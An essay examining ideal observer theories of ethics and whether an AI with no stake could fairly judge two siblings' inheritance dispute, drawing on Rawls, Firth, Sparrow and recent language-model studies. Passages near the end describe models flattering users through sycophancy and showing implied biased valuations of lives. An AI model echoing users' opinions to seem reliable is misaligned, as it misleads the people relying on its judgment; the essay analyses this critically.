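A judge could also have too much sympathy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls considered a spectator who is impartial and perfectly sympathetic, and who therefore experiences everybody's desires as if they were his own. He thought this spectator would end up as a utilitarian, for the following reasons:

1. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person receives both.
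2. The spectator experiences everyone's desires as his own, so he treats different people's gains and losses as if they all occurred in one life.
3. He will therefore approve of whatever produces the greatest total satisfaction, whoever has to pay for it.
4. But people are separate, and one person's gain does not repay another person's loss.

Suppose that moving 30,000 from the carer to the other sibling would reduce the carer's satisfaction by 20 units and increase the other sibling's by 25. It makes sense for a single person to give up 20 units to gain 25. Rawls's spectator approves of the transfer for the same reason, even though the carer loses 20 units and receives none of the 25.

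Rawls also pointed out that loving several people doesn't settle what to do when their interests conflict. An aunt who loves both siblings equally wants each to have more of the house. In his own theory, people choose principles of justice without knowing which position in society they will occupy. He called them "mutually disinterested", meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests, although each has a great deal at stake. Because none of them knows whether they will be the carer or the other sibling, self-interest leads them to consider both positions.

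Smith's defenders can say that Rawls criticised a different spectator, since Smith's spectator imagines being one person at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith believed that people's moral judgments always concern the motives and well-being of particular individuals, not a good that a group holds jointly. A spectator who imagined being the carer could share the carer's resentment at losing 30,000 for someone else's benefit. The other sibling's 25 units of satisfaction wouldn't cancel that resentment, although the spectator would have to consider that sibling's feelings too.

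A utilitarian can reply that counting each person's interests equally is a way of taking separate people seriously. Hardly anyone thinks the separateness of persons rules out every tradeoff between them. For example, drivers who pull over for an ambulance each lose a minute to help a stranger who will never repay them. Rawls's point shows that such tradeoffs need a justification, but not that they are always wrong.

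The argument also seems to be an objection to adding up feelings more than to sympathy. A judge who had shared both siblings' feelings could add them up, but could also give priority to whichever sibling would be worse off, or ask whose complaint was better founded. Sympathy doesn't determine which of these methods the judge uses. A judge can also merge people without feeling anything for them. A robot that followed Gips's formula, with equal weights for everyone, would approve of the transfer because 25 is more than 20.

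### Williams's overwhelmed observer and alien rulers

In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006 after his death, Bernard Williams asked what would happen if an observer took in all the suffering on Earth at once. Ordinary people's sympathy filters out most of it, a limitation that an ideal observer might be expected to overcome. Williams thought that someone who lacked this filter and acted on what they felt would destroy the planet if they could. He concluded that such an observer is not a good model for human beings.

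Firth's theory is more vulnerable to this objection than Smith's, because Firth's observer has to imagine everything vividly and at the same time. A defender can reply that the observer would also take in every pleasure, friendship and piece of good news. Williams's story leaves these out, and whether the total would be unbearable depends on how much good there is in the world.

Smith's method suggests a different reply. Most people who suffer don't want anyone to destroy the planet. A spectator who imagined being each of them in turn would share their pain, but also their wish to go on living and to see their children grow up. An observer who wants to end everything feels the pain but forgets that it belongs to people who have these wishes.

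Hume's distinction between judging and feeling also helps explain how a judge can recognise that a thousand people's exhaustion matters more than one person's without feeling a thousand times as upset. Doctors and aid workers make such judgments every day, and would probably judge less well if their distress grew in proportion to the number of people suffering. Being unable to feel in proportion may therefore be an advantage for a judge who has to consider very many people, provided that the judge still gives everyone the right weight.

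In another of Williams's stories, the judges are perfectly calm aliens who come to rule Earth. They are benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted, and they know human history well. They conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove the human race. Frazer's alien adviser, who tells colonists how to share out a planet, has much the same qualifications. Williams thought that humans could reasonably resist, and that someone who sided with the aliens would face the question "Which side are you on?" He didn't believe that the universe had a point of view, so he didn't claim that human beings matter more than others from that point of view.

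The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and racial conflicts, often to silence anyone who thinks the other side has a point. He considered loyalty to one's race a bad reason for rejecting a fair verdict, and saw loyalty to one's species as no better. He accepted that if the aliens were as fair and well informed as Williams described, humans should side with them.

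The plan to remove all human beings is also some evidence that the rulers are not as benevolent as described, since rulers who understood human beings would know how much most of them want to live. But the plan would make sense to rulers who cared only about the total welfare in their part of the universe. Those rulers would have sympathy for everybody and still do to humanity what Rawls's spectator does to the carer.

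A less alarming version of this could happen to the siblings. An AI that cared equally about everyone might tell them to sell the house and give all 300,000 to strangers who need it more. This might be the best use of the money, but the siblings asked what they owe each other. They could tell the AI to consider only the two of them, much as Hume limited his judge to a narrow circle. But an AI with unlimited sympathy might reasonably ask why it should leave the strangers out.

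## Why disinterested judges can disagree or be wrong

Suppose one AI tells the siblings to give the whole house to strangers, while another considers only what the siblings owe each other. Both AIs could have no stake in the outcome, know all the facts and care enough about everyone, yet disagree about whose interests count in this case. So the siblings can't settle their dispute just by finding a judge with these qualities.

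### Whether ideal observers could disagree

In a 1955 exchange with Firth, Brandt raised the problem that two observers might meet every condition for being ideal and still react differently. Suppose both know about the free rent and have vividly imagined the nursing. One is by temperament more moved by sacrifice, so she approves of giving the carer 165,000. The other is more moved by a parent's wish to treat children alike, and approves of 150,000. Neither favours a particular sibling, each would judge all similar families the same way, and both temperaments are normal.

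On Firth's wording, a division is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it. If one ideal observer would not approve of 165,000 and another would not approve of 150,000, both siblings would be mistaken. They would still be contradicting each other, as *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* maintains. Firth's theory would also still be absolutist, because no division would be right for one person and wrong for another, but very few moral claims might be true.

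A defender of Firth can instead deny that the two observers are possible. People who disagree about a case like this usually accuse each other of missing something, failing to imagine it, or taking sides. Firth built his list of traits from such criticisms. If neither observer has any of these faults, it is hard to say what either could criticise in the other, and perhaps they would agree. Charles Taliaferro defended Firth in 1988 against Thomas Carson, who had argued that ideal observers could differ. Carson replied in *Could ideal observers disagree?* (1989).

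Nobody can test whether ideal observers would agree, but Carson's view seems easier to defend because it needs only one difference in temperament to survive full information, whereas Firth's needs every such difference to disappear. In a passage Ben-Moshe quotes, Carson also says that the answer could vary by topic. If all ideal observers would agree about some moral questions but not others, only the first group has objectively correct answers. The observers might all condemn a sibling who hid 30,000 of the estate, yet disagree about what someone deserves for six years of nursing.

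Ben-Moshe defends a view of this type, in which a universal spectator gives weight to everyone an act affects. This spectator rules out slavery and genocide but leaves many other questions to local standards. In the siblings' case, the spectator could forbid anyone to discount a daughter's nursing on the grounds that she is a daughter. Whether relatives should be paid for care at all might depend on the standards where the family lives.

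*Ideal disagreement* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that possible disagreement between ideal judges matters as much as actual disagreement. The post contrasts this with thermometers, where I have a reason to doubt mine if yours actually gives a different reading, but not if I merely imagine one that does. This seems right, because if two judges could know everything, reason perfectly and still differ, then the facts and good reasoning don't determine an answer, whether or not the judges exist.

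An actual AI is more like a thermometer. The siblings needn't worry just because they can imagine a second AI recommending a different figure, but they should worry if they consult a second AI and it actually does.

### Putting the right values into the observer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why adding a trait such as justice or wisdom to the observer doesn't do much to settle the disagreement. People who aren't wise themselves don't know what an ideally wise observer would choose. And if a wise observer is one who always judges properly, and proper judgments are the ones this observer makes, the definition is circular.

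The theory is circular if it defines the observer as having correct moral values. Without those values, the observer might be indifferent to the nursing, or as spiteful as the creature Hume imagined, and nothing determines its verdict.

Jonathan Harrison thought Firth's theory already faced this dilemma. In a 1971 passage that Campbell quotes, he asked why an ideal observer should be dispassionate and consistent, if not because we approve of those traits. He compared this to rigging an election, because we keep changing the definition of the observer until it approves of what we already approve of.

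Campbell defends his own theory, in which the observer cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures. His description of the observer doesn't use the words "morally valuable", so the definition isn't circular. He admits that he chose benevolence partly because of his existing moral beliefs. He thinks it is harmless for a theorist's beliefs to guide the choice of observer, because someone has to decide what the theory is about. An observer who cared only about destroying red barns in Ohio, for example, would have nothing to do with morality. The answer could also be fixed beforehand by facts about value that existed independently of anyone's reactions, and such facts would refute his theory.

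This reply keeps the theory from being empty, but it doesn't settle disputes between people who start from different beliefs. Someone who thinks promises matter for their own sake could use the same method to build an observer who cares about promises. Campbell could argue that his observer makes the theory simpler. The siblings would then have to choose between observers, which is hardly easier than choosing between figures for the house.

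David Enoch has a related objection, which Ben-Moshe discusses. It makes sense to check the time on a working watch because the watch tracks the time, which doesn't depend on it. But someone who thinks the observer's reactions make things right can't say that informed observers are better at tracking what is right, because there would be nothing independent of those reactions to track. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* takes up the same issue and notes that philosophers who hold this view rarely give all our actual responses a role, and instead privilege some.

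Ben-Moshe answers that people already give some responses more weight than others in ordinary arguments. If somebody praises lifelong solitude without understanding what it would be like, others stop treating that person as a competent judge of it. They also discount the views of onlookers who are ignorant or have a stake. The impartial spectator just extends this practice. Enoch thinks the practice assumes that there are objective facts to get right, and Ben-Moshe doesn't claim to have refuted him. The siblings can leave this question open because they want an AI's figure as evidence of what is fair. They can treat the AI like Enoch's watch, provided they have some way to tell that it is working.

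### Benevolent observers and virtuous ones

Firth requires the ideal observer to be normal, which allows all sorts of human temperaments. Campbell gives his benevolent observer only the simplest psychology it needs, which removes the most likely source of disagreement between observers.

In the siblings' case, Campbell's observer would ask which division leads to the most welfare, because Campbell holds that welfare is the only essential moral value. It would consider how much each sibling needs the money and whether rewarding carers encourages other people to nurse their parents. It would not hold that the nursing created a debt that the siblings must honour even when doing so does no good. People who believe in such debts will think that Campbell has described the wrong observer.

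Campbell calls his theory a non-standard form of utilitarianism and accepts some of utilitarianism's least popular results. One is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of flourishing people. Two benevolent observers may well agree about this, but many philosophers who know the arguments do not. Two theorists might also define different observers if one thinks welfare is pleasure and the other thinks it is getting what you want.

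In *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, Kawall (2004) gives the observer whose approval makes an act right several virtues, not just benevolence. Honesty would lead the observer to approve of telling the truth, and benevolence to disapprove of torturing puppies. This observer could recognise a debt of gratitude to the carer.

To avoid circularity, Kawall needs to say what a virtue is without mentioning right action. A common proposal is that virtues are the traits people need to flourish. Kawall uses it as an illustration but doubts that it will work in any simple form. He also has to explain why the observer disapproves of torturing puppies. If it disapproves because torture is already wrong, it only detects wrongness. Kawall replies that the observer's character makes it care about suffering, and that it weighs this against its other concerns to reach an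 overall verdict, without having to detect wrongness.

Two virtuous observers might weigh their concerns differently. Kawall seems willing to accept this when he discusses humour. Suppose a joke is funny if the comedian John Cleese would find it funny while sober, attentive and aware of all its references. Another master of comedy might not laugh. Kawall suggests that the joke can still be funny, because it is enough that one such judge would find it so.

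That makes sense for jokes, since nobody has to decide for everyone else whether a joke is funny. It is less helpful with the house. If one virtuous observer approves of 165,000 for the carer and another approves of 150,000, both divisions would be right, but the siblings can carry out only one. They could toss a coin if both accepted that either result would be fair, but neither does, which is why they asked the AI.

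Kawall wrote the paper to answer a different criticism, by the philosopher Nick Zangwill. Zangwill argued that if rightness consists of an observer's approval, people who do what is right simply because it is right are really just seeking approval, which seems shallow even if the observer is sophisticated. Kawall compares two imaginary women, only the first of whom has a shallow motive. Brandi wants saints to like her because saints are popular. Alicia wants to do what the Buddha or Albert Schweitzer would approve of because she wants to lead a good life.

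Ben-Moshe adds a story about how somebody might come to resemble Alicia. A child enjoys his mother's praise for a drawing until it bothers him that his brother drew it. Later, even praise for his own drawings may not satisfy him, because his mother has a personal stake in praising him, so he looks for a more impartial judge.

These replies seem to answer Zangwill, but they also show how much the worth of a judge's approval depends on the judge's character. Kawall remarks that nobody wants Hitler's moral approval, or Gandhi's when he is on hallucinogens. If Hitler had been disinterested but kept the same values, his approval would still not have been worth having.

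### Accepting that the answer is relative

If no description of the observer removes the disagreement, a philosopher can accept the disagreement and treat moral truth as relative. Brandt once suggested that "it would be wrong to do that" means that I would feel obliged not to do it if I were normal, impartial and fully informed. On this view, the carer and the other sibling are each making a claim about their own feelings under those conditions, and both claims could be true. Brandt later abandoned this suggestion.

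They could also be false, so this kind of relativism is more demanding than the view that everyone's opinion is correct. If the carer claims 180,000 only because she has forgotten about the free rent, she is wrong by her own standard. The siblings could correct such mistakes and narrow their disagreement without assuming they would reach the same figure.

Any remaining disagreement would be awkward to describe. LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, by David Velleman, gives the example of two African peoples. The Kikuyu say there is nothing wrong with female circumcision, and the Mbuti say there is. According to the relativist, both may be right, because each is talking about what is wrong for its own members. They still disagree in practice about how to treat young women, but there is no claim that one accepts and the other denies.

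A person who is tall by Mbuti standards is tall in one sense. Velleman notes that relativists have to show that an act can likewise be morally wrong by Mbuti standards. Otherwise, they have only reported that groups have different customs. Relativism also wouldn't settle a dispute between two siblings who have inherited one house. A relativist could tell them that 165,000 is fair by one standard and 150,000 by the other, but they would still have to divide the house.

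### How people with no stake divide other people's money

Economists have tested how far actual spectators agree. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden had about 1,000 people each in the United States and Norway decide how much two workers should earn. The workers were real people who had done a job online. One was due to receive six dollars and the other nothing, and the spectator could move money between them. The spectators gained nothing from their choice and didn't know the workers, so they were disinterested in almost exactly the sense meant here.

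Each spectator saw one of three versions:

- A lottery had decided which worker would get the six dollars.
- The six dollars would go to the more productive worker.
- A lottery had decided, and moving money was costly, because the lucky worker lost two dollars for every dollar the other gained.

The researchers compared the versions to estimate how common three views of fairness were. Egalitarians divide the money equally even if one worker was more productive. Libertarians leave the money where it is even if luck decided who got it. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from productivity but not inequality that comes from luck.

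| View of fairness | United States | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian | about 15% | about 36% |
| Meritocrat | about 38% | about 43% |
| Libertarian | about 29% | about 21% |

Spectators in the two countries differed mainly over what was fair. The cost of moving money had a similarly small effect on both groups. The differences within each country were at least as striking. Two Americans with no stake could easily disagree, and no view had a majority in either country.

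*Fairness Across the World*, a later study by the same team and Erik Sørensen, extended this approach to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. It also found large differences in what people consider fair, so the disagreement is hard to dismiss as peculiar to Norwegians and Americans.

These results don't show that ideal observers would disagree. A spectator in Oslo and one in Ohio may make different guesses about how hard the workers tried or how much they need six dollars, and full information would correct those guesses. The spectators also had no reason to imagine the workers' lives in detail. But the situation was very simple, and everyone who saw the same version received the same description. A missing fact probably doesn't explain why one person thinks productivity deserves a reward and another doesn't.

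People judging the siblings could disagree in a similar way. A spectator who thinks effort creates a claim would favour the carer, while one who thinks children should inherit equally would give each sibling 150,000. By consulting more people with no stake, the siblings would learn how common each view is, but not which is correct.

### Duties to family, friends and promisees

The workers in the experiments were strangers to each other, but the siblings and their parent were a family. Critics of impartiality suspect that an impartial judge will overlook what people owe to those close to them. Most people would think a parent monstrous if she regarded her own child as just one among millions.

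The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents loyalty as another difficulty in defining an ideal observer. It isn't clear why people elsewhere should take an observer who is loyal to her own country as their example, or how she can be an example to anybody if she is above loyalty.

The difficulty is smaller if we distinguish a partial judge from an impartial judge who approves of people favouring those close to them. Suppose an old man across the road was sicker than the siblings' parent and had nobody to help him, but the carer nursed the parent anyway. The aunt approves because the carer is her goddaughter, and she would have been less impressed if the other sibling had done the same. A neighbour approves because she thinks people may put their own parents first. She would approve just as much if the siblings had swapped roles, or if the old man had had a son who nursed him and ignored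 the siblings' parent.

The aunt is a partial judge, but the neighbour is impartial, even though she approves of partiality in the people she judges. Similarly, an observer with no country could approve of a Norwegian's loyalty to Norway and a Canadian's loyalty to Canada.

Philosophers disagree about why such a judge should approve of partiality. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, describes this as a debate about whether partiality is derivative or fundamental. On Campbell's view, it is derivative. His observer cares equally about everyone, but wants parents to love their own children in particular because the world tends to go better if they do. Those who consider partiality fundamental think it needs no such explanation. Lange surveys three main accounts, which trace the special value to a person's projects, to personal relationships, or to the individuals themselves.

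The two sides can give different advice about the house. Suppose a professional would have nursed the parent just as well for much less than the carer gave up, and the parent wouldn't have minded. If partial care matters only for its results, the carer made an expensive mistake, and it is harder to see why the other sibling should pay for it. If the relationship matters in itself, the carer may have had a good reason to nurse the parent personally.

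Thomas Nagel accepts that everyone's good is equally important from an impersonal point of view, but asks whether that point of view should dominate people's decisions, given that each person has their own life to live. A judge who thinks it should might say that the carer was obliged to give up paid work if this did the most good. A judge who shares Nagel's doubts could say that the carer did more than anyone could demand, which might strengthen the carer's claim to a larger share.

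Judges can divide in the same way over promises. Suppose the parent promised the carer an extra 30,000 in the third year but never changed the will. A judge who cares only about welfare would ask what good it would do to keep the promise now that the parent is dead. Another judge might think the promise still binds the heirs, however much or little good keeping it would do. Both judges are impartial, since neither would answer differently if the siblings swapped places. A judge who overlooks special duties therefore does so because of their values, not their impartiality.

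### Where an AI's values come from

Human spectators get their values from their temperament, upbringing and society. An AI model gets its values from training, which includes the text it learns from, the answers human raters prefer, and any written principles its developer uses. Developers make different choices about all three, so two models with nothing at stake could still disagree about the house.

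*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen, 2025) suggests that such disagreements are common. It compares how seven models assigned blame in more than 10,000 personal quarrels from Reddit. The models were fairly consistent when they judged the same quarrel again, but they often disagreed with one another, and their verdicts differed substantially from those of the forum's users. A model's consistency may therefore make it seem more authoritative than it is, because another model may give a different answer just as consistently.

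Some of this disagreement could reflect differences in sycophancy, since the writer of each post was a party to the quarrel. A second study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, gave 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI scenarios in which they had to choose between two legitimate values. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so this number doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. The results do show that developers' written principles leave many conflicts unresolved, which a model's training then has to settle in some other way.

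Models can also have values that no developer would have written down. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred the values that best explained their choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If this reflected a real preference, it might violate even Firth's definition of disinterest, because defining "Japanese" requires the proper name of a country.

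That condition is doubtful. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested similar surveys of models' values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), and found that small changes in how they presented the questions could greatly change the results. A single implied exchange rate may therefore reflect a survey's format more than a stable value. This only partly helps the siblings, since an AI whose values depend on the wording of a question isn't a reliable judge either.

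Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to have more similar values. But the models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, which could make them agree even if they are wrong. Their similarity therefore may not mean that they are converging on the truth, the way Firth's observers are supposed to. Developers have since replaced most of the models in all four studies, and newer ones may agree with one another more or less than those did.

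The siblings can at least find out which values a figure depends on by asking the AI what it assumed about the price of care, the authority of the will and any promises, then having it recalculate with each assumption changed. If the carer's share stays near 165,000, they can worry less about the AI's values. If it ranges from 150,000 to 180,000, those assumptions matter more than the AI's lack of a stake.

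### What people would want if they knew more

Developers could try to have an AI work out what people's values would become under better conditions, instead of choosing its values directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He also imagined people growing up further together, influencing one another as they changed.

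This resembles an ideal observer theory with many observers, each of whom starts as an actual person. The AI would predict whether the siblings, and everyone else, would think that care creates a debt if they learned and reflected more, so a programmer wouldn't have to decide the question.

Yudkowsky expected that people's extrapolated wishes might conflict. He wanted the AI to act where they agreed, and thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He used "spread" for unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wishes, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as they are now. An AI that found too much spread in what people would think about paying relatives for care should presumably not impose an answer.

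This caution is sensible, but it might leave the proposal without an answer to the questions people most need help with. The proposal would work well for the missing rent, because almost anyone who learned about the rent would want to take it into account. But if extrapolated people remained as divided as the Norwegian and American spectators, the proposal would not settle whether the siblings should depart from the will.

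In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper problem for the view that a person ought to do whatever an idealised version of that person would want. The idealising process could give someone new information in different orders, change their intelligence before or after their emotions, or let them reflect alone or with other people. The resulting versions may want different things, and Carlsmith doubts that anything makes one of them the true authority. Asking a further idealised self to choose between them doesn't help, because somebody would have to decide how to produce that self too.

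This is Brandt's objection applied to a single person. Suppose one version of the carer first reads hundreds of memoirs by people who nursed their parents, and comes to see unpaid care as work that families exploit. Another first lives through the other sibling's six years, and comes to see the nursing as a gift that loses its meaning if anyone pays for it. Each later learns everything the other knows, but interprets it according to what she already believes. They still disagree, even though they started out as the same person and neither has a stake in the actual carer's money.

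Carlsmith suggests treating the wiser versions of ourselves that we imagine more like advisers. One of his examples is a ghostly copy of himself that could travel anywhere, observe anything and take as long as it liked to think before reporting back. He would have good reason to listen to such a copy, but he thinks that at some point people have to decide for themselves which of these possible selves to trust. An AI that could predict both versions of the carer might report that one would ask for 165,000 and the other would accept 150,000, but the carer would still have to decide which to follow.

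## Whether people should defer to a judge with nothing at stake

So far, having no stake has counted in the AI's favour, though it isn't enough to make the AI a good judge. Some philosophers think it counts against the AI. In their view, an adviser that has nothing to lose and cares about nothing has no authority to tell a carer what six years of nursing were worth.

### Computers that don't "give a damn"

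John Haugeland's remark that computers don't "give a damn" comes from a 1979 paper on whether machines could understand ordinary language. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes on the paper, retells his story about a friend's pet rat. The rat usually followed her around campus, but one day a dog frightened it and it ran up inside the leg of her jeans. She sheepishly let down the jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", variously suggesting that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought a translator would have to appreciate that the incident was embarrassing to choose the right one.

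His argument has three premises:

1. Understanding what people say often requires understanding embarrassment, shame or guilt.
2. Only a being with a sense of itself, and of how that self could suffer damage, can understand those feelings.
3. Computers have no sense of self.

If he was right, the siblings' AI could misread the family. Suppose the carer never asked the parent for wages. Most people would guess that the carer was ashamed to ask a dying parent for money. A judge who didn't understand shame might take the silence as proof that the nursing was a gift.

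However, present language models can usually translate such a story correctly, and could suggest why the carer kept quiet. Either these models have a sense of self, which few people believe, or the second premise is too strong, at least for practical understanding of this kind. A defender of Haugeland could reply that the models rely on the writing of people who have felt embarrassed, and may fail where that writing offers little guidance. That would be a reason to check the AI's reading of unusual families, but not to dismiss its readings altogether.

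The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's remark into a theory of judgment. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Elliott Hauser explains in a review of the book that judgment in this sense depends on deference to the world. People who judge hold their ideas answerable to how things are and have a sense of what will follow if they are wrong. An early medical program might have recommended boiling a patient's kidney to cure an infection, because nothing in the program connected its rules to a living patient.

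Cantwell Smith also says that judgment is dispassionate, so he can't mean that a judge should stand to gain from the verdict. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains "giving a damn" as having "skin in the game", but that phrase can mean two things. An aunt who is owed money by one of the siblings has a stake in who wins. A retired judge who helps the family for free, and who would be mortified to treat either sibling unfairly, cares about getting the answer right. A disinterested judge can't have the aunt's kind of stake but can still care in the way the retired judge does. An AI with no stake in the house might also not care about getting the answer right, and Cantwell Smith objects only to that lack of care.

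Caring about being right can become a stake. A judge who has announced a figure of 180,000 might be reluctant to lower it after hearing about the free rent, because that would mean admitting a mistake. But a judge who doesn't care about being right may never look for the mistake.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Cantwell Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealised and gives less guidance than he thinks about when to use AI. Hauser similarly asks what Cantwell Smith would say about people who lack judgment, since people were racist and sexist long before algorithms existed. The siblings may have to choose between an AI that can only reckon and an uncle who is capable of judgment but too tired to exercise it. To choose well, they need to know how often and how badly each goes wrong. Cantwell Smith recommends always combining these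 systems with human judgment, but this would help only if the people involved exercised their judgment.

### Whether advice needs a life behind it

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) starts from an imaginary case. Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam, an only child, has to decide. He installs an app that has learned from ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly that night.

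Sparrow thinks most readers will find Adam foolish and shallow, but not Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, or Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to repair his car. If the advice they get turns out to be wrong, Brian and Charles can comfort themselves that they relied on a sensible source. Adam's remorse would be about his own decision, whoever had advised him.

Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that moral problems belong to particular people in a way that engineering problems don't. He doesn't mean that ethics is a matter of opinion, and he accepts that people can sensibly ask for moral advice. But he thinks that the source of the advice matters, because the same words can be profound when an admirable person says them and banal on a tea towel. His argument against machines as advisers runs roughly as follows:

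1. Moral advice has authority only if the adviser can stand behind it.
2. Standing behind it requires a life that could show that the adviser understands what is at stake, and a face, body and voice that could show whether the adviser is serious.
3. Machines have neither.
4. So a machine's moral advice has no more authority than advice in a book.

Suppose the aunt once quarrelled with her brother over a will and never spoke to him again. She tells the other sibling that 30,000 isn't worth a lifelong quarrel, and the AI gives the same advice in the same words. The aunt's advice has more force, but partly because she has seen what such quarrels do to a family, and that experience is evidence. If the siblings somehow knew the AI was right about such things as often as she was, its advice would be equally good evidence.

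The other sibling could still ask the AI, "What would you know about losing a brother?", but couldn't fairly ask the aunt that. The sibling would be challenging the AI's standing to give the advice, without showing that the advice is wrong. A heavy smoker may have no standing to lecture a friend about cigarettes but may still be right that the friend should quit.

Sparrow would object to this separation. He holds that the personal nature of ethics makes it impossible to calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, and that ethical expertise does not exist. These claims are hard to reconcile with his view that moral questions have right and wrong answers and that some people are wise. If the aunt is wise because she notices what others miss, she should be right more often than they are, even if the difference is hard to measure.

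The case of Adam also makes consulting an app look worse than it has to, because Adam doesn't ask the app for reasons or think about the answer. If he had spent a week talking to doctors and friends, and had used the app to find considerations he had missed, he would seem much less shallow. The siblings' problem also differs from Adam's, because each sibling has a claim against the other. People regularly take such disputes to judges whose life histories they know nothing about.

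Judges do have to answer for their rulings, though, and Sparrow and Flenady (2025) base a second argument on this in *The Testimony Gap*. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it with reasons. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't really mean it, because she doesn't understand that she would have to run if it were true. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't bear moral responsibility either, so they can't assert or testify to anything. On their view, a machine's output justifies a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for it.

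This seems too strong as a claim about evidence. A smoke alarm's beeping is a good reason to leave the house, even though nobody blames the alarm when it is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that a manufacturer is accountable for the alarm. But a family who found an old alarm of unknown make, and saw it detect smoke correctly fifty times, would also have good reason to leave when it beeped.

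Responsibility matters more for what the siblings can do when the advice is bad. If a solicitor carelessly recommends 180,000, the other sibling can complain or sue. The solicitor knows this, and so has a reason to be careful whichever sibling wins. If the AI makes the same mistake, the siblings need some person or company to answer for it. Without one, they have good reason not to treat the AI's figure as binding, even if they learn a lot from it.

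### How anyone could recognise a reliable judge

The reply to Sparrow assumed that the siblings knew how often the AI was right. Several philosophers have doubted that people could know this about any idealised judge. Linda Zagzebski, whom *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* quotes at length, argues that we can guess an ideal observer's response only as far as we can approach its standpoint ourselves. Anyone can try to be impartial, but imagining knowing and picturing everything is much harder. Sayre-McCord similarly argued, on Hume's behalf, that an omniscient observer would be no use as a shared standard.

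Kawall answers that we can predict a reaction without adopting the point of view behind it. A zoologist can learn how a bat will respond to an obstacle without being able to echolocate. Similarly, ordinary people can tell that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture. They only have to be reliable about such things, not certain.

They also don't need to know that they know. If knowing something required knowing that one knew it, that second piece of knowledge would require a third, and so on without end. Kawall therefore relies on a reliabilist theory of knowledge, under which a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a method that usually gives true results, even if the believer can't prove that it does.

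Critics may still worry that an omniscient observer would react to facts that nobody would expect to matter, such as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall thinks we have no reason to take this worry seriously. He points to moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. She knew a great deal about poverty, and there is no sign that she based her decisions on facts like the movements of comets. People can study what exemplars do and feel, ask their advice, and imitate them. Kawall says that anyone who thinks more knowledge or virtue would have changed Day's commitments needs to explain why.

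This is a good defence of the claim that moral knowledge is possible, but it doesn't help much with choosing an adviser. If the siblings' AI is reliable, then on Kawall's theory they might come to know from it that 165,000 is fair. But they would believe an unreliable AI's wrong figure just as confidently, so they can't tell from their own confidence which kind of AI they have. Exemplars raise the same problem, because a person has to recognise someone as good before learning from her, and a neighbour who thinks the poor deserve their poverty won't choose Dorothy Day.

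Liu (2023), in *On Moral AIs*, calls the machine version of this problem a bootstrapping problem. People want machines to help with moral judgment because human judgment is faulty, but they have to use that faulty judgment to build the machines and to decide whether they work.

The obvious test is to compare the AI's answers with one's own, but this can favour the wrong AI. Suppose a sibling is right about a share *p* of yes-or-no moral questions and the AI is right about a share *a*. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on this share of the questions:

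ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

If a sibling is right on 70 per cent of questions and an AI is right on 90 per cent, the two would agree on only 66 per cent. A sycophantic AI that correctly guessed and repeated the sibling's opinions would agree every time, but would be right on only 70 per cent of questions. The sycophantic AI would therefore look much better than the more accurate one on a test of agreement with the sibling.

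The siblings can improve the test by keeping their views to themselves and starting with questions that hardly anyone gets wrong. If *p* is 0.99, the AI that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with them on 89 per cent of the questions, so agreement is a good measure of accuracy. But an AI that gets easy questions right, such as whether heirs should hide money from each other, may still be a poor guide to what someone deserves for doing the nursing.

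Other checks, such as swapping the siblings' names or rewording the same facts, can reveal a fault even if nobody knows the right answer. The siblings can also check the AI's factual claims, such as what home carers earn. But these checks would miss an AI that consistently gave too little weight to daughters' work, if its account had no other faults, unless somebody thought to replace the daughter with a son.

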